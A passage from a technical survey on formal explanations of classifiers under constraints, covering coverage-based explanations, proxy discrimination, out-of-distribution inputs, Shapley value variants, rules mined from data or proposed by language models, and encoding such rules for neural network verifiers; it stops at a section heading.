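To remedy this, Cooper and Amgoud compare explanations by *coverage*, the set of allowed inputs to which an explanation applies. One explanation *strictly subsumes* another if it covers every allowed input that the other covers and at least one more. A *coverage-based explanation* is a set of feature values that suffices under the constraint and that no other sufficient set strictly subsumes.

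This removes all the unwanted explanations in Cooper and Amgoud's three examples:

| Example | Kept | Inputs covered | Removed | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that reads only f1 | {f1 = 0} | 2 | {f2 = 0} | 1 |
| Woman or pregnant | {woman} | 2 | {pregnant} | 1 |
| Eleven features | {f11 = 1} | 638 | any five of the others | 32 each |

Wider coverage sometimes requires a longer explanation. In the slides, a classifier decides who may enter a master's course in computer science. It admits applicants who have a degree in computer science, maths or electrical engineering, have taken at least one of two courses, programming and algorithmics, and have either a final exam mark of 60 or more or a year of work experience. Under the constraints, every computer science graduate has taken both courses, and everyone with both courses and a mark of at least 60 has one of the three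 degrees.

One applicant has a computer science degree, a mark of 65, courses in programming and algorithmics, and no work experience. The constrained sufficient explanations are {computer science degree, mark} and {mark, programming, algorithmics}. The longer one covers everyone the shorter one covers, plus mathematicians and engineers with the same mark and courses, so it is the only coverage-based explanation. The classifier checks the degree, but this explanation omits it because the second constraint guarantees one.

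Gorji and Rubin considered a similar requirement but left it out because it can eliminate shorter explanations. In their example of a patient with a head injury, the requirement would leave only the four-part explanation, which is also closer to how the tree works, since the patient's branch tests age bands 6 and 7 but not band 1.

A coverage-based explanation can contain redundant features. Suppose students have a computer science degree exactly when they have taken both courses. The two explanations for the applicant then cover the same students, and so does the set that combines them. Nothing strictly subsumes the combined set, so it counts as coverage-based despite its redundant features. The *minimal* version of the definition therefore requires that no proper subset is also coverage-based. The *preferred* version also keeps only one explanation from each group with equal coverage. For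 the applicant, that leaves either the degree and the mark or the mark and the two courses.

Cooper and Amgoud compare the definitions on seven properties, such as that no explanation contains a removable feature and that no decision gets two equivalent explanations. Only the preferred version over the whole allowed feature space has all seven, but its explanations are harder to compute. None of the properties requires the classifier to read the features that an explanation cites.

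### When two features always agree

Suppose the input (0, 1) in the first example also cannot occur, so f1 and f2 always agree. Then {f1 = 0} and {f2 = 0} both cover only (0, 0). The preferred version reports one of them, but the definition does not require it to be the one that the classifier reads.

Coverage can even favour an explanation that cites an unread feature. Suppose we replace the classifier in the eleven-feature example with one that ignores f11 and checks whether at least five of the other ten features are on. Its output is the same on every allowed input, so the coverage-based explanation is still {f11 = 1}, even though f11 is now the only feature the classifier does not read. The definition removes narrow explanations, which in the earlier examples happened to be the ones that cite unread features.

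A better measure of coverage would not solve this, because a definition of sufficient explanation cannot always both ignore forbidden inputs and avoid unread features. One of Gorji and Rubin's requirements was that a classifier's outputs on forbidden inputs should make no difference to its explanations. Suppose two features, f1 and f2, always agree, and one classifier reads only f1 while the other reads only f2. The classifiers differ only on forbidden inputs, so under this requirement they must have the same explanation. If explanations may cite only features that the classifier reads, the first classifier's explanation cannot contain f2 and the second's cannot contain f1. Their shared explanation must then be the empty set, which does not guarantee the output.

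Someone who can inspect the model can easily choose the second option by trying to delete the unread features first. These deletions always succeed, because the remaining features alone determine the output. The rest of the procedure then works only with features that the classifier reads. This helps with a small decision tree, but much less with a neural network, which usually gives every feature some weight.

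### Protected attributes and their proxies

Which features a model reads matters when the law forbids using one, such as gender or ethnicity. Darwiche and Hirth, in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020), call a decision biased if it is based on such a *protected* feature. Sonna and Grastien, in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025), give a precise test, under which a decision is biased if changing only the protected feature would change it. Without constraints, a decision is biased exactly when every sufficient explanation of it contains the protected feature. This follows from the duality between sufficient and contrastive explanations, since {gender} is a contrastive explanation if changing gender alone flips the decision.

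A constraint can make a biased decision pass this test. Sonna and Grastien use a rule learned from German Credit, a public dataset of loan records. Under this rule, no female applicant is both single and borrowing for a car. Suppose a model reads only gender, approving every man and refusing every woman. For a single man who wants a car loan, the ordinary explanation is {gender}. With the rule, {single, car} is also sufficient, because every allowed applicant who fits it is a man. An auditor who receives that explanation would not see gender in it. Checking all the explanations does not help either, because not all of them contain gender. Changing only the man's gender would produce a single woman who wants a car loan, and the rule excludes her.

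The coverage-based definition would catch this case, since {gender} covers all men and {single, car} covers only some of them, but it would miss it if some other feature always agreed with gender. A constraint that removes a protected feature from an explanation is not always suspect. In Cooper and Bousdira's employee bonus example, the constraint removed "male" from the explanation of a model that treated men and women alike.

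Sonna and Grastien prove that the problem arises whenever the constraint allows a *proxy*, a feature that in some cases reveals the protected one. They start with any unbiased model and a real person whose gender the proxy reveals. Changing only that person's gender produces an impossible person, one the constraint excludes. They then reverse the model's decision for this impossible person. The new model is biased according to the test, but it treats every real person exactly as the old one did.

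They conclude that the test is inadequate when there are constraints, and use the constraint to find proxies. They call an explanation a factor of proxy discrimination if it omits the protected feature but every real person it applies to has the same value for that feature. A model is biased if, for at least one person, every explanation either contains the protected feature or is such a factor. The model that approves only men counts as biased under this definition, because {gender} contains the protected feature and {single, car} applies only to men.

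Sonna and Grastien's main example is Yahya, a man whom a small neural network rates as a good credit risk. The explanation for this rating consists of his age, savings, the duration of his last credit, the purpose of the loan (a car) and his marital status (single). It does not mention gender, but under the learned rule it applies only to men, so they classify the decision as biased.

The paper's appendix undermines this example. It gives an explanation for another applicant, Hawa, a single woman borrowing for a car. She has the same values as Yahya for all five features in his explanation, and the network also classifies her as a good risk. Under the rule, she cannot exist. If women like Hawa do apply for loans, Yahya's explanation is not limited to men, and the case for proxy discrimination fails. The absence of single women with car loans from one dataset is weak evidence that none exist.

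Sonna and Grastien also separate bias from unfairness. They look for an equivalent explanation for women, with the same age, savings and duration but a different marital status, and find that it leads to the same decision. They conclude that Yahya's decision is fair even though it is biased. Their conclusion depends on a mapping of which men and women count as equally able to repay. The network cannot supply this mapping, so somebody has to choose it.

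*Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) looks for proxies within the model. It formally defines "proxy use" and gives algorithms for detecting and removing it, but leaves the question of which uses are inappropriate to a separate normative judgement.

### Whether unrealistic inputs should count

Explanations based only on realistic inputs may cite features the model ignores, while explanations based on all inputs depend on inputs that will never occur. Researchers disagree about which problem is worse, and much of the debate concerns *feature-importance* methods, which score each feature instead of selecting a sufficient set.

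In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue for excluding unrealistic inputs. Many methods score a word by removing it from a text, or replacing it with a placeholder, and measuring how much the model's confidence changes. The altered text is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's output depends heavily on things like the random weights with which training began. People expect an explanation to show what the model learned from its data, so Hase and colleagues call these explanations "socially misaligned", meaning that they convey a different kind of information. In their simplest example, a model learns to label single words as positive or negative. If the placeholder never appears in training, the model's output for it cannot come from the data, yet every explanation relies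 on that output.

They tested the idea by training models on texts with words removed as well as on complete ones. Average accuracy on ordinary test data fell by only 0.7 points, while accuracy on texts with missing words improved by up to 22.9 points. Importance scores changed a great deal. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, random search found words whose removal lowered the model's confidence by an average of 55.78 points for the standard model and 31.62 for the retrained one. This is good evidence that unfamiliar inputs had distorted the original scores. But this remedy makes the inputs familiar by changing the model, so it can't be used to explain a model already in use.

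Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, apply the argument to sufficient explanations. They imagine a decision tree that sorts small images into the digits 0 and 1. Some pixels may be enough to identify every real 0, but the solver can fill in the rest with part of a cat. The tree might classify the resulting image as a 1, in which case those pixels no longer suffice.

A model can also be designed to deceive explanation tools. In 2020 Slack and colleagues showed that a model can discriminate on real inputs but not on the artificial ones that popular explanation tools generate, so the tools miss the discrimination. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose that explanations should not depend on what a model does away from the *data manifold*, the region where realistic inputs lie. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to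 Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) adopts the same principle for sets of models that behave alike on realistic data. It also proposes that explanations should reveal differences in behaviour between such models. The two requirements conflict if the models differ only off the manifold.

The deception does not work against an ordinary sufficient explanation. If changing only a real applicant's gender flips the decision, gender belongs to every such explanation of that decision, whatever the model does on other inputs. A solver needs only that one counterexample to reject an explanation that omits gender, whereas tools that average over artificial inputs can miss the discrimination if the model does not discriminate on most of them.

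The basic argument for including unrealistic inputs is that the model's outputs for them are part of what it computes. Hase and colleagues concede much of this, writing that when a trained model's confidence falls after a word is replaced, there is no doubt that the replacement caused the fall. A model whose training included such inputs would be a different model.

### True to the model or true to the data

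Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither side is right in general. They discuss *Shapley values*, which divide a prediction among the features. The method adds the features one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the expected output. There are two ways to compute the expected output when only the features in S are known:

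> observational: the average of f(x) over realistic inputs that agree with v on S
>
> interventional: the average of f(x) when the features in S have their values in v and the rest vary independently of them

The observational version resembles an explanation with a constraint, because the known features limit the values the others can take. The interventional version can combine values that never occur together, much like an explanation without a constraint.

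An example in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) shows the effect on an unread feature. The model outputs x1 and ignores x2. Each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two are equal with probability p. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the Shapley values divide the difference of 0.5 between the features. Interventional values give all of it to x1. If p = 0.9, observational values give 0.3 to x1 and 0.2 to x2. If p = 1, they give 0.25 to each, so the features tie, as they did under coverage.

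Chen and colleagues found the effect in health data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not among the model's inputs, so its interventional value is zero. It still received credit under the observational version because it correlates with the features the model does use. They point out that this could help detect bias, since a model may depend on a sensitive feature through others that correlate with it. They add that simpler correlation checks can do the same.

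They then compare two uses. In the first, applicants want to know how to reduce their predicted risk of defaulting on a loan. The researchers ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set as many as ten of them to their averages, one after another. The interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk much faster. This was almost bound to happen, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is exactly how much the output changes when you set that feature to its average. The researchers also changed features one by one without checking whether an applicant could do so.

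In the second use, biologists want to know which genes affect the response to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. Observational values identified more of the 40 than interventional values did, because the model had picked some genes from correlated groups and ignored others that mattered. Interventional values did about as well when the model spread its weight across correlated genes, and that model took seconds to fit, while the observational calculation took six hours. Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the purpose, but that most explanations are meant to explain the model and should therefore be true to it.

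Other researchers are reluctant to choose between observational and interventional Shapley values. Kumar and colleagues, in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), had already argued that both have serious problems. Observational values require a further model of how the features are related, and interventional values rely on unrealistic inputs. They also note that giving credit to an unread feature can be useful, as with redlining, where a lender's model uses a proxy for a protected attribute. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) splits the value to show the separate effects of the model and of the dependencies between features. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) also finds faults in both versions when features are correlated, and suggests using causal relationships instead. Sarpong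 and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method" and ask researchers to report their assumptions with their results.

With sufficient explanations, an auditor can run the query with and without the rule. For the model that approves only men, the query without the rule returns {gender}, the feature the model reads. The query with the rule can return {single, car}, and a further check shows that, under the rule, only men fit that description. An auditor who has only the second explanation also needs the rule, because without the rule the explanation is false for any single woman who wants a car loan.

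## Constraints from encodings, experts and mined rules

When an explanation comes with a rule, whether an auditor should believe the rule depends largely on where it came from. *Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees* lists three origins: the encoding of the features, the knowledge of the person requesting the explanation, and data mining. A rule from the encoding has no exceptions because it follows from arithmetic or the meaning of a variable. An expert's rule is only as reliable as the expert, and a mined rule is supported only by the absence of exceptions in one dataset.

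### Rules that follow from the encoding

A decision tree tests conditions such as "income at least $30,000", and its explanations can use these conditions instead of the raw features. In an example from *Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees*, a tree approves a loan for an applicant who earns $45,000 and has repaid an earlier loan. In raw features, the explanation is "income = $45,000", which applies only to people who earn exactly that amount. The tree's conditions give two explanations that each cover many more applicants, "income at least $40,000" and "income at least $30,000 and has repaid a loan".

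However, the conditions depend on each other, so a solver that treats them as separate yes-or-no variables will allow an applicant who earns at least $40,000 but less than $30,000. Two kinds of rule prevent this. For numbers, passing a higher threshold implies passing every lower one. For categories, no two values of a feature can hold at once, and if the list of values is complete, one of them must hold.

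Software can write these rules automatically from the type of each feature. It can't determine the type from the values, since a column of zeros, ones and twos may contain quantities or codes for red, yellow and green. *PyXAI* (2024) presents a Python library for explaining decision trees, random forests and boosted trees. The user declares each feature to be numerical, categorical or binary, and the library derives the rules and adds them to the search.

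PyXAI's *Theories*, a page of the library's documentation, shows the effect on a small loan model. The model approves anyone who earns at least $30,000, and anyone who earns at least $20,000 and has repaid an earlier loan. It rejects an applicant who earns $18,000 and has not repaid one. All three of the model's conditions are false for her:

| | Smallest contrastive explanations | Applicant they describe |
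|---|---|---|
| No types declared | "at least $30,000" becomes true | earns at least $30,000 and less than $20,000 |
| Types declared | "at least $30,000" and "at least $20,000" become true | earns at least $30,000, no repaid loan |
| | "at least $20,000" and "has repaid a loan" become true | earns $20,000 to $30,000, repaid loan |

When types are declared, the library leaves the redundant lower threshold out of the first explanation it prints, so the applicant still reads the advice to earn at least $30,000. The practical benefit of declaring types is that the search now finds the second option, which it had skipped without them because that option seemed to need one more change than the impossible one.

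Encoding rules make explanations coherent, but not necessarily short. The documentation also explains a prediction for one applicant in Australian Credit Approval, a public dataset of 690 credit card applications. One-hot encoding turns its 14 features into 38, and a random forest of 100 trees tests 1,378 conditions on them. With the types declared, the explanation gives one value for each category it mentions, but it still has 16 conditions on 13 of the 14 features. This may be partly because it is what PyXAI calls a "majoritary reason". A random forest predicts by majority vote, and a majoritary reason guarantees the individual votes of more than half the trees. This is easier to compute than a guarantee for the whole forest, but it can include conditions that the forest as a whole doesn't need.

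Somebody still has to declare the types correctly. In the credit data, one feature has declared values of 1 to 5 and 7 to 9, presumably because no application in the file has a 6. As with the shirt colours earlier, a rule that requires exactly one of these eight values would exclude any future applicant whose value is 6.

### Rules from people who know the field

Encoding rules do not exclude a pregnant man, because pregnancy and sex are separate features and each value is valid on its own. The constraint has to come from someone who knows that the combination is impossible. Gorji and Rubin used such knowledge when they wrote down the order of play in tic-tac-toe as a constraint.

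Researchers have used expert rules more widely in the search for *counterfactuals*, which are changed versions of an input that get a different output. *FCx* (2026) distinguishes "hard" constraints, which experts write as logical rules, from "soft" ones, which causal discovery algorithms infer from data. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa, 2025) enforces dependencies between features during the search, with an application to cybersecurity for email marketing.

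*PACE* (2026) states its rules in answer set programming, a logic language for describing a problem and searching for solutions. The researchers compared this approach with five others on 1,000 people from the Adult census data. Methods without constraints, and methods that generate realistic-looking inputs, changed the prediction more often than PACE did, but their suggestions frequently violated the rules. PACE's suggestions never did, because its search rejects any that break a rule. The researchers leave acquiring rules automatically to future work.

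Rules written for counterfactuals can't always be reused in a proof, because some of them restrict how an input may change rather than which inputs are possible. The rule "the applicant cannot become younger" makes sense when advising a 50-year-old. As a constraint on completions, it would exclude every applicant under 50, and an explanation that relies on it could be false for any of them.

An expert can give a reason for a rule, which other people can check or dispute. Experts also know about cases that a dataset lacks. But writing rules takes time, and people forget exceptions, such as the tunnel in the earlier example that stays dry in the rain. Few experts would list every dependency in a table with dozens of features.

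### Mining rules from the training data

Yu and colleagues automate the work by extracting rules from the data that trained the classifier. The procedure is:

1. Delete the class column, so that the rules relate features only to each other.
2. Choose a feature and one of its values, such as Status = Married, and pretend that this value is the class to predict.
3. Ask a solver for a short rule that predicts the value and has no exception in the training data.
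4. Save the rule, block it, and ask for another, until there are none left or the search reaches a limit.
5. Repeat with the other values of the feature, and then with the other features.

Step 3 uses a MaxSAT solver, which must meet some requirements and should meet others as far as possible. Here the objective is to keep the rule short. Every rule the solver returns is minimal, meaning that removing any condition from the "if" part would create an exception.

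In the six sample records from the census example, with Status as the pretend class, the method finds "if Relationship = Husband, then Status = Married" (r2 above) and the same rule for wives. With Relationship as the pretend class, it finds that every married man is a husband.

Yu and colleagues also list "every married woman is a wife", but this rule is not minimal for these records. All three women in the table are wives, so the shorter rule "every woman is a wife" has no exception either and replaces it. The shorter rule is false, and combined with the rules that husbands and wives are married, it excludes every separated woman and every separated husband. The decision list predicts under 50k for all the remaining separated people, so {Status} alone becomes a sufficient explanation for the separated man, even though a real separated woman would get the opposite prediction. The full dataset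 would contain counterexamples to this rule, but even a large dataset can lack counterexamples to false rules about rarer groups.

One rule can take several forms. "Every married man is a husband" is equivalent to the clause "not married, or not a man, or a husband", which also expresses "a married person who is not a husband is a woman" and "a man who is not a husband is not married". A clause with k parts can be written as k different rules, and the solver would find each one when the feature it predicts was used as the pretend class. The method therefore adds each new clause to the solver as a condition, which blocks all its other forms at once. Yu and colleagues report that this makes the search much faster.

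The user can also limit the search by running time, by the number or length of rules, or by *support*, the share of records to which a rule applies and for which it holds. In practice, some very long or rarely applicable rules never shortened an explanation. If some records were not used for mining, the user can test the rules on them and discard any rule with too many exceptions.

### How often the mined rules held

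Yu and colleagues tested 24 public datasets. They divided the numeric features into four, five or six intervals, which produced 62 versions. They mined each version five times, leaving out a different fifth of the records each time and testing the rules on it. A search with no limit on rule length found an average of 2,116 rules per dataset, and a search limited to rules of up to five conditions found 1,964. Either search took less than 30 seconds for 59 of the 62 datasets.

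The rules had an average accuracy of 99.08% on the test records, with little difference between short and long rules. The paper defines accuracy as the proportion of test records that violate a rule, but the figure must be the proportion that satisfy it. This measure can overstate how reliable a rule is, because a record satisfies "if A, then B" whenever A is false. If A is true of one record in a hundred, a rule that fails every time it applies still has an accuracy of 99%. The average also measures each rule separately, whereas an explanation may need many rules to hold together.

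The researchers compared their MaxSAT method with Eclat, an established algorithm for finding values that occur together in a table. They set Eclat to keep only rules with 100% *confidence*, meaning that every record that meets the "if" part also meets the "then" part. Eclat finished on 58 of the 62 datasets, while the MaxSAT method finished on all of them and was usually at least as fast.

Eclat returned more rules than the MaxSAT method, mainly because it cannot express "not". Suppose a feature x₁ can be 0, 1 or 2. The MaxSAT method can express "if x₁ is not 0, then x₂ = 1" as one rule, while Eclat needs separate rules for x₁ = 1 and x₁ = 2. Both sets of rules shortened sufficient explanations and lengthened contrastive ones, but Eclat's extra rules slowed the solver on boosted trees for both kinds of explanation.

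### Size and speed of the explanations

Yu and colleagues tested the MaxSAT rules on decision lists, whose results appeared earlier, and on boosted trees and binarised neural networks. Boosted trees add up the scores of many small trees, here 25 per class. Binarised neural networks restrict their weights and signals to two values, which makes them easier to translate into logic. The networks tested were small, and the largest had layers of 64, 32, 24 and 2 neurons. The table gives the average number of features in the smallest sufficient explanation, without and with the rules.

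| Dataset | Boosted trees | Binarised neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5.02 → 2.84 | 7.51 → 3.00 |
| Compas | 3.91 → 3.09 | 4.40 → 2.79 |
| Lending | 1.99 → 1.80 | 4.36 → 2.49 |
| Recidivism | 6.04 → 4.04 | 7.01 → 4.01 |

Some individual explanations shrank far more, such as one for a neural network that fell from 17 features to 2. In the table, sufficient explanations changed least for boosted trees on Lending, because an explanation with only two features can't shrink much. Contrastive explanations for the same model and dataset had one of the largest changes, growing from an average of 1.00 feature to 2.04.

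The researchers repeated the mining with no limit on rule length and recorded the rules that each shortened explanation relied on. On Adult, Compas and Lending, at least 89% of these rules had five conditions or fewer. On Recidivism, between 26% and 29% had more than five, so the earlier limit of five probably made some explanations for that dataset longer than necessary.

The rules add formulas for the solver to process, but they also reduce the number of inputs it has to consider. The average times per explanation, in milliseconds, were:

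| Classifier | Sufficient, without → with rules | Contrastive, without → with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Decision lists | 2 → 1 | 1 → 2 |
| Boosted trees | 80 → 82 | 97 → 151 |
| Binarised neural networks | 196 → 152 | 179 → 199 |

Yu and colleagues write that the rules make sufficient explanations significantly faster to compute for all three classifiers. The averages support this for neural networks and, as far as the rounded figures can show, for decision lists, but not for boosted trees. Contrastive explanations took longer to compute with the rules in every case, because they contain more features and the solver has to make more checks to find them.

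### Testing LIME, SHAP and Anchor against the rules

Most explanation tools in common use estimate which features matter by changing the input and observing the outputs, without proving anything. LIME fits a simple weighted formula to the model's behaviour near the input. SHAP estimates Shapley values, and Anchor searches for a few feature values that keep the output the same for nearly all the inputs it samples.

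Yu and colleagues used a solver to check how often the features these tools select are enough to guarantee the output. LIME and SHAP give every feature a weight, so the researchers kept only the features whose weights supported the prediction. They then repeated the check with the mined rules as a constraint. The table shows the percentage of explanations that passed with and without the rules.

| Tool | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarised neural networks |
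|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6.1 → 31.1 | 38.3 → 60.6 | 8.2 → 47.9 |
| SHAP | 49.5 → 91.7 | 72.9 → 93.8 | 58.9 → 95.0 |
| Anchor | 24.0 → 73.9 | 13.9 → 73.0 | 6.6 → 70.1 |

Both checks used the same explanations from the tools and differed only in which inputs counted as counterexamples. Without the rules, the solver could reject an explanation because of an impossible person, such as a husband who is not married.

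No score could have fallen, because a constraint only removes counterexamples. False rules would also have raised the scores, so the improvement is not evidence that the rules are true. If the rules are true, the second score in each pair is fairer, as Yu and colleagues argue, and earlier studies without constraints made these tools look much worse than they are on realistic inputs.

A high score also doesn't mean that an explanation is good, since an explanation that lists every feature would always pass. The researchers found that most of the explanations that passed contained many more features than necessary, and that the excess was larger with the rules in place. The failures are more informative, because they show that an explanation left out something that could change the output. Even with the rules, more than two thirds of LIME's explanations for decision lists failed in this way.

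### Adding mined rules to the encoding

In *Leveraging Association Rules for Better Predictions and Better Explanations*, Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues (2025) combine mined rules with rules from the encoding. They first train a decision tree or random forest and rewrite each training record as a list of the model's conditions, each marked true or false. The encoding rules connect these conditions to each other. A mining algorithm then searches for further rules with 100% confidence, starting with those with the most support and skipping any that conflict with a rule already kept.

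Some of the mined rules predict the class and do not describe which inputs can occur, so the researchers use them to correct the model's predictions. This slightly improved random forests on 12 of the 13 datasets they tested. They add the remaining rules to the encoding rules as constraints on the explanations.

Their running example is a random forest that decides on loans of $100,000. It approves an applicant in his early thirties who has a permanent job and an income of $52,000. Under the encoding rules, one explanation is that he is over 25, is not over 60, and earns more than $50,000. Audemard and colleagues then suppose that the miner has found a rule that everyone over 25 and not over 60 earns more than $50,000, and that the user trusts it. The explanation no longer needs the income condition and mentions only the applicant's age. The rule is invented to show the mechanism, but relying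 on such a rule can mislead. The shorter explanation also covers a 40-year-old who earns $20,000, whom the forest would reject.

The researchers varied the number of mined rules from 100 to 100,000. For each input, they generated up to 100 majoritary reasons and kept the shortest, both with and without the mined rules. The table shows the average percentage reduction in length for random forests on six of the datasets.

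| Dataset | Records | 100 rules | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cnae | 1,080 | 16.8 | 21.4 | 41.7 | 96.7 |
| Divorce | 170 | 9.5 | 43.1 | 82.9 | 82.6 |
| Arrowhead (0 vs 2) | 146 | 5.3 | 14.2 | 25.6 | 72.8 |
| Biodegradation | 1,055 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 5.4 | 37.4 |
| Compas | 6,172 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.4 |
| Balance | 576 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The Balance dataset is a useful check on the method because it leaves little for a true rule to forbid. It describes weights on a scale with four features that take five values each, and its 576 records cover almost all of the 625 possible combinations. The mined rules did not shorten any explanations on this dataset.

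At the other extreme, many of the rules for a dataset like Arrowhead are probably coincidences. The forest tests about 341 conditions, and each can appear in a rule as true or false. This gives more than 50 million possible rules with three conditions, but there are only about 100 training records to refute them. Many of these rules would hold in every record even if the conditions were unrelated. The 73% reduction may therefore come largely from excluding inputs that could occur but are missing from a small training set.

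The experiment cannot settle this because, before measuring the explanations, the researchers discarded every test input that violated a mined rule. The definition requires this, since an explained input must satisfy the constraint. But the discarded inputs are real inputs that show a rule to be false, and the results tables do not include how many there were.

The rules add little computing time. The researchers replace full logical reasoning with *unit propagation*, which applies a clause only when all but one of its parts have been ruled out, and then concludes that the last part must be true. Unit propagation never draws a conclusion that the rules don't support, but it can miss consequences that need a more complex argument, so an explanation may include an unnecessary condition. Even with 100,000 rules, computing an explanation took less than a second on average.

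### Rules proposed by language models

A miner has no access to the meaning of a column, so it cannot distinguish "every husband is married" from a coincidence. Since 2025, several groups have used large language models to propose rules from column names and descriptions, then tested them on data. They aim to check tables for errors or generate realistic synthetic data rather than explain classifiers, but explanations need the same kind of rules.

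*Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents* (Zhao, Guan and Liu, 2026) gives an LLM a description of the dataset, a summary of each column and 100 sample rows. The LLM proposes equations, such as "subtotal = unit price × quantity", inequalities, such as "delivery is no earlier than the order", and rules about which categories can occur together. A program tests each proposal on the whole table. If a proposal fails, the program returns up to 20 of the rows that break it, and the LLM has up to three attempts to revise it.

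The researchers tested the rules on rows that the models had not seen, half of them altered to violate a known constraint. They compared the full procedure with a single prompt without testing. For rules about categories, the accuracy of detecting violations rose from 72.1% to 98.7% with GPT-5.6 Luna and to 98.2% with Claude Sonnet 5. For inequalities, it rose from 84.2% to 91.7% with Luna and from 81.5% to 95.9% with Sonnet. The single prompt was already almost perfect on equations.

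These rules would need two changes before a solver could use them in a proof. Zhao and colleagues keep a rule if at most 0.5% of the rows it applies to violate it, so some rules may already have exceptions in the table. That is reasonable for synthetic data, where leaving out a few unusual cases does no harm, but a guarantee that relies on such a rule can be false for a person in the table. Someone would also have to translate the equations from Python into the solver's language. Zhao and colleagues note that passing the test on the full table shows that a rule agrees with the data, not that it is correct in meaning.

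*Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) separates the two sources of evidence more. The language model proposes rules using only the dataset's description and column definitions, and the training data are used only afterwards, to filter or revise those proposals. A rule that survives therefore has some support from the meaning of the columns and, separately, from the records. A coincidence in the data is unlikely to become a rule, because the proposals aren't based on the records. A common misconception could still become one if the data contain no exception to it.

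Language models also make mistakes. *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025) describes some rules that are far too narrow, such as one requiring every latitude to lie between 40.71271 and 40.71279, and others that valid new data are likely to violate. Early trials also produced contradictory rules, so the researchers added filters to remove them.

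Contradictory rules are particularly harmful in a proof because they may go unnoticed. Suppose one rule is "if A, then B" and another is "if A, then not B". Together they forbid every input with A. If the explained input has A, it violates one of the rules, and a simple check reveals the problem. If it does not have A, it satisfies both rules, but the solver still excludes every input with A, so the explanation can omit any feature that was needed only because of those inputs.

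## Encoding constraints for a neural network verifier

A solver can use a rule only if it is in a form the solver accepts. This is easy for decision lists and trees because their tools already work with logical formulas. Neural network verifiers have a narrower format. They take a network, an input region and an output condition, and many require the region to be a *box*, which gives each feature its own interval regardless of the others. A box can keep a person's age between 18 and 90, but it can't express a rule that links age to another feature.

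### Adding a rule to the query

The query is still a search for an input that agrees with the fixed features but gets a different output. In *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues also give the solver an interval for each feature.

Their example is a network with three features, each between 0 and 4, and two hidden neurons:

> y₁ = relu(2x₁ + x₃)
>
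> y₂ = relu(x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

Here relu(t) equals t if t is positive and 0 otherwise. The network predicts class 1 if y₁ is at least 4y₂, and class 2 otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 3), y₁ is 5 and y₂ is 0, so the network predicts class 1. Features 1 and 3 together are a sufficient explanation. Feature 3 alone is not sufficient, because the completion (0, 4, 3) gives y₁ = 3 and y₂ = 1, so the network predicts class 2.

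Now suppose features 2 and 3 can never add up to more than 6. This rules out the counterexample, where they add up to 7. With x₃ fixed at 3, this constraint keeps x₂ at 3 or below, so y₂ is always 0 and the network always predicts class 1. Feature 3 is then a constrained sufficient explanation by itself.

The only change to the query is the added constraint x₂ + x₃ ≤ 6. Solvers based on the simplex method, the standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, can use this constraint directly because they already represent the network's weighted sums in the same way. Mixed-integer solvers, which also allow whole-number variables, can use it directly too.

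### Rules as inequalities

Many rules about categories are linear inequalities too, once each category has a variable that is 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't. "Every husband is married" becomes h − m ≤ 0, where h stands for husband and m for married. The inequality fails only when h = 1 and m = 0, which describes an unmarried husband. Other rules from earlier sections work the same way:

| Rule | Inequality |
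|---|---|
| Every husband is married | husband − married ≤ 0 |
| Every man who is not in a family is separated | male + not-in-family − separated ≤ 1 |
| At most one of three shirt colours | red + yellow + green ≤ 1 |
| Exactly one month | January + … + December = 1 |

"At least one of these statements is true" becomes a sum that must be at least 1, with 1 − x standing for "not x". The rules that Yu and colleagues mined have this form, so each can be written as one inequality.

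An "or" between conditions on numbers is harder to encode. For example, a rule might say that nobody under 24 has worked for more than ten years. If x₁ is years of work and x₂ is age, the rule allows an input when x₁ ≤ 10 or x₂ ≥ 24. These inputs form an L-shaped region, which no set of linear inequalities can describe because a line segment between two points in the region can pass outside it.

One solution is to run two queries, one with x₁ ≤ 10 and the other with x₂ ≥ 24. Each region is a box, so any verifier can handle it. The explanation holds if it passes both queries. But ten such rules can require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 queries.

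The other solution is an extra variable z that must be 0 or 1. If years of work range from 0 to 60 and ages from 16 to 90, the rule becomes:

> x₁ ≤ 10 + 50z
>
> x₂ ≥ 24 − 8(1 − z)

When z is 0, the first line requires x₁ ≤ 10 and the second allows any age. When z is 1, the first line allows any number of years and the second requires x₂ ≥ 24. A mixed-integer solver then chooses which cases to explore. It already handles an "or" for each relu, since either the relu's input is negative and its output is 0, or its input is at least 0 and its output equals its input.

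### What Marabou and VNN-LIB accept

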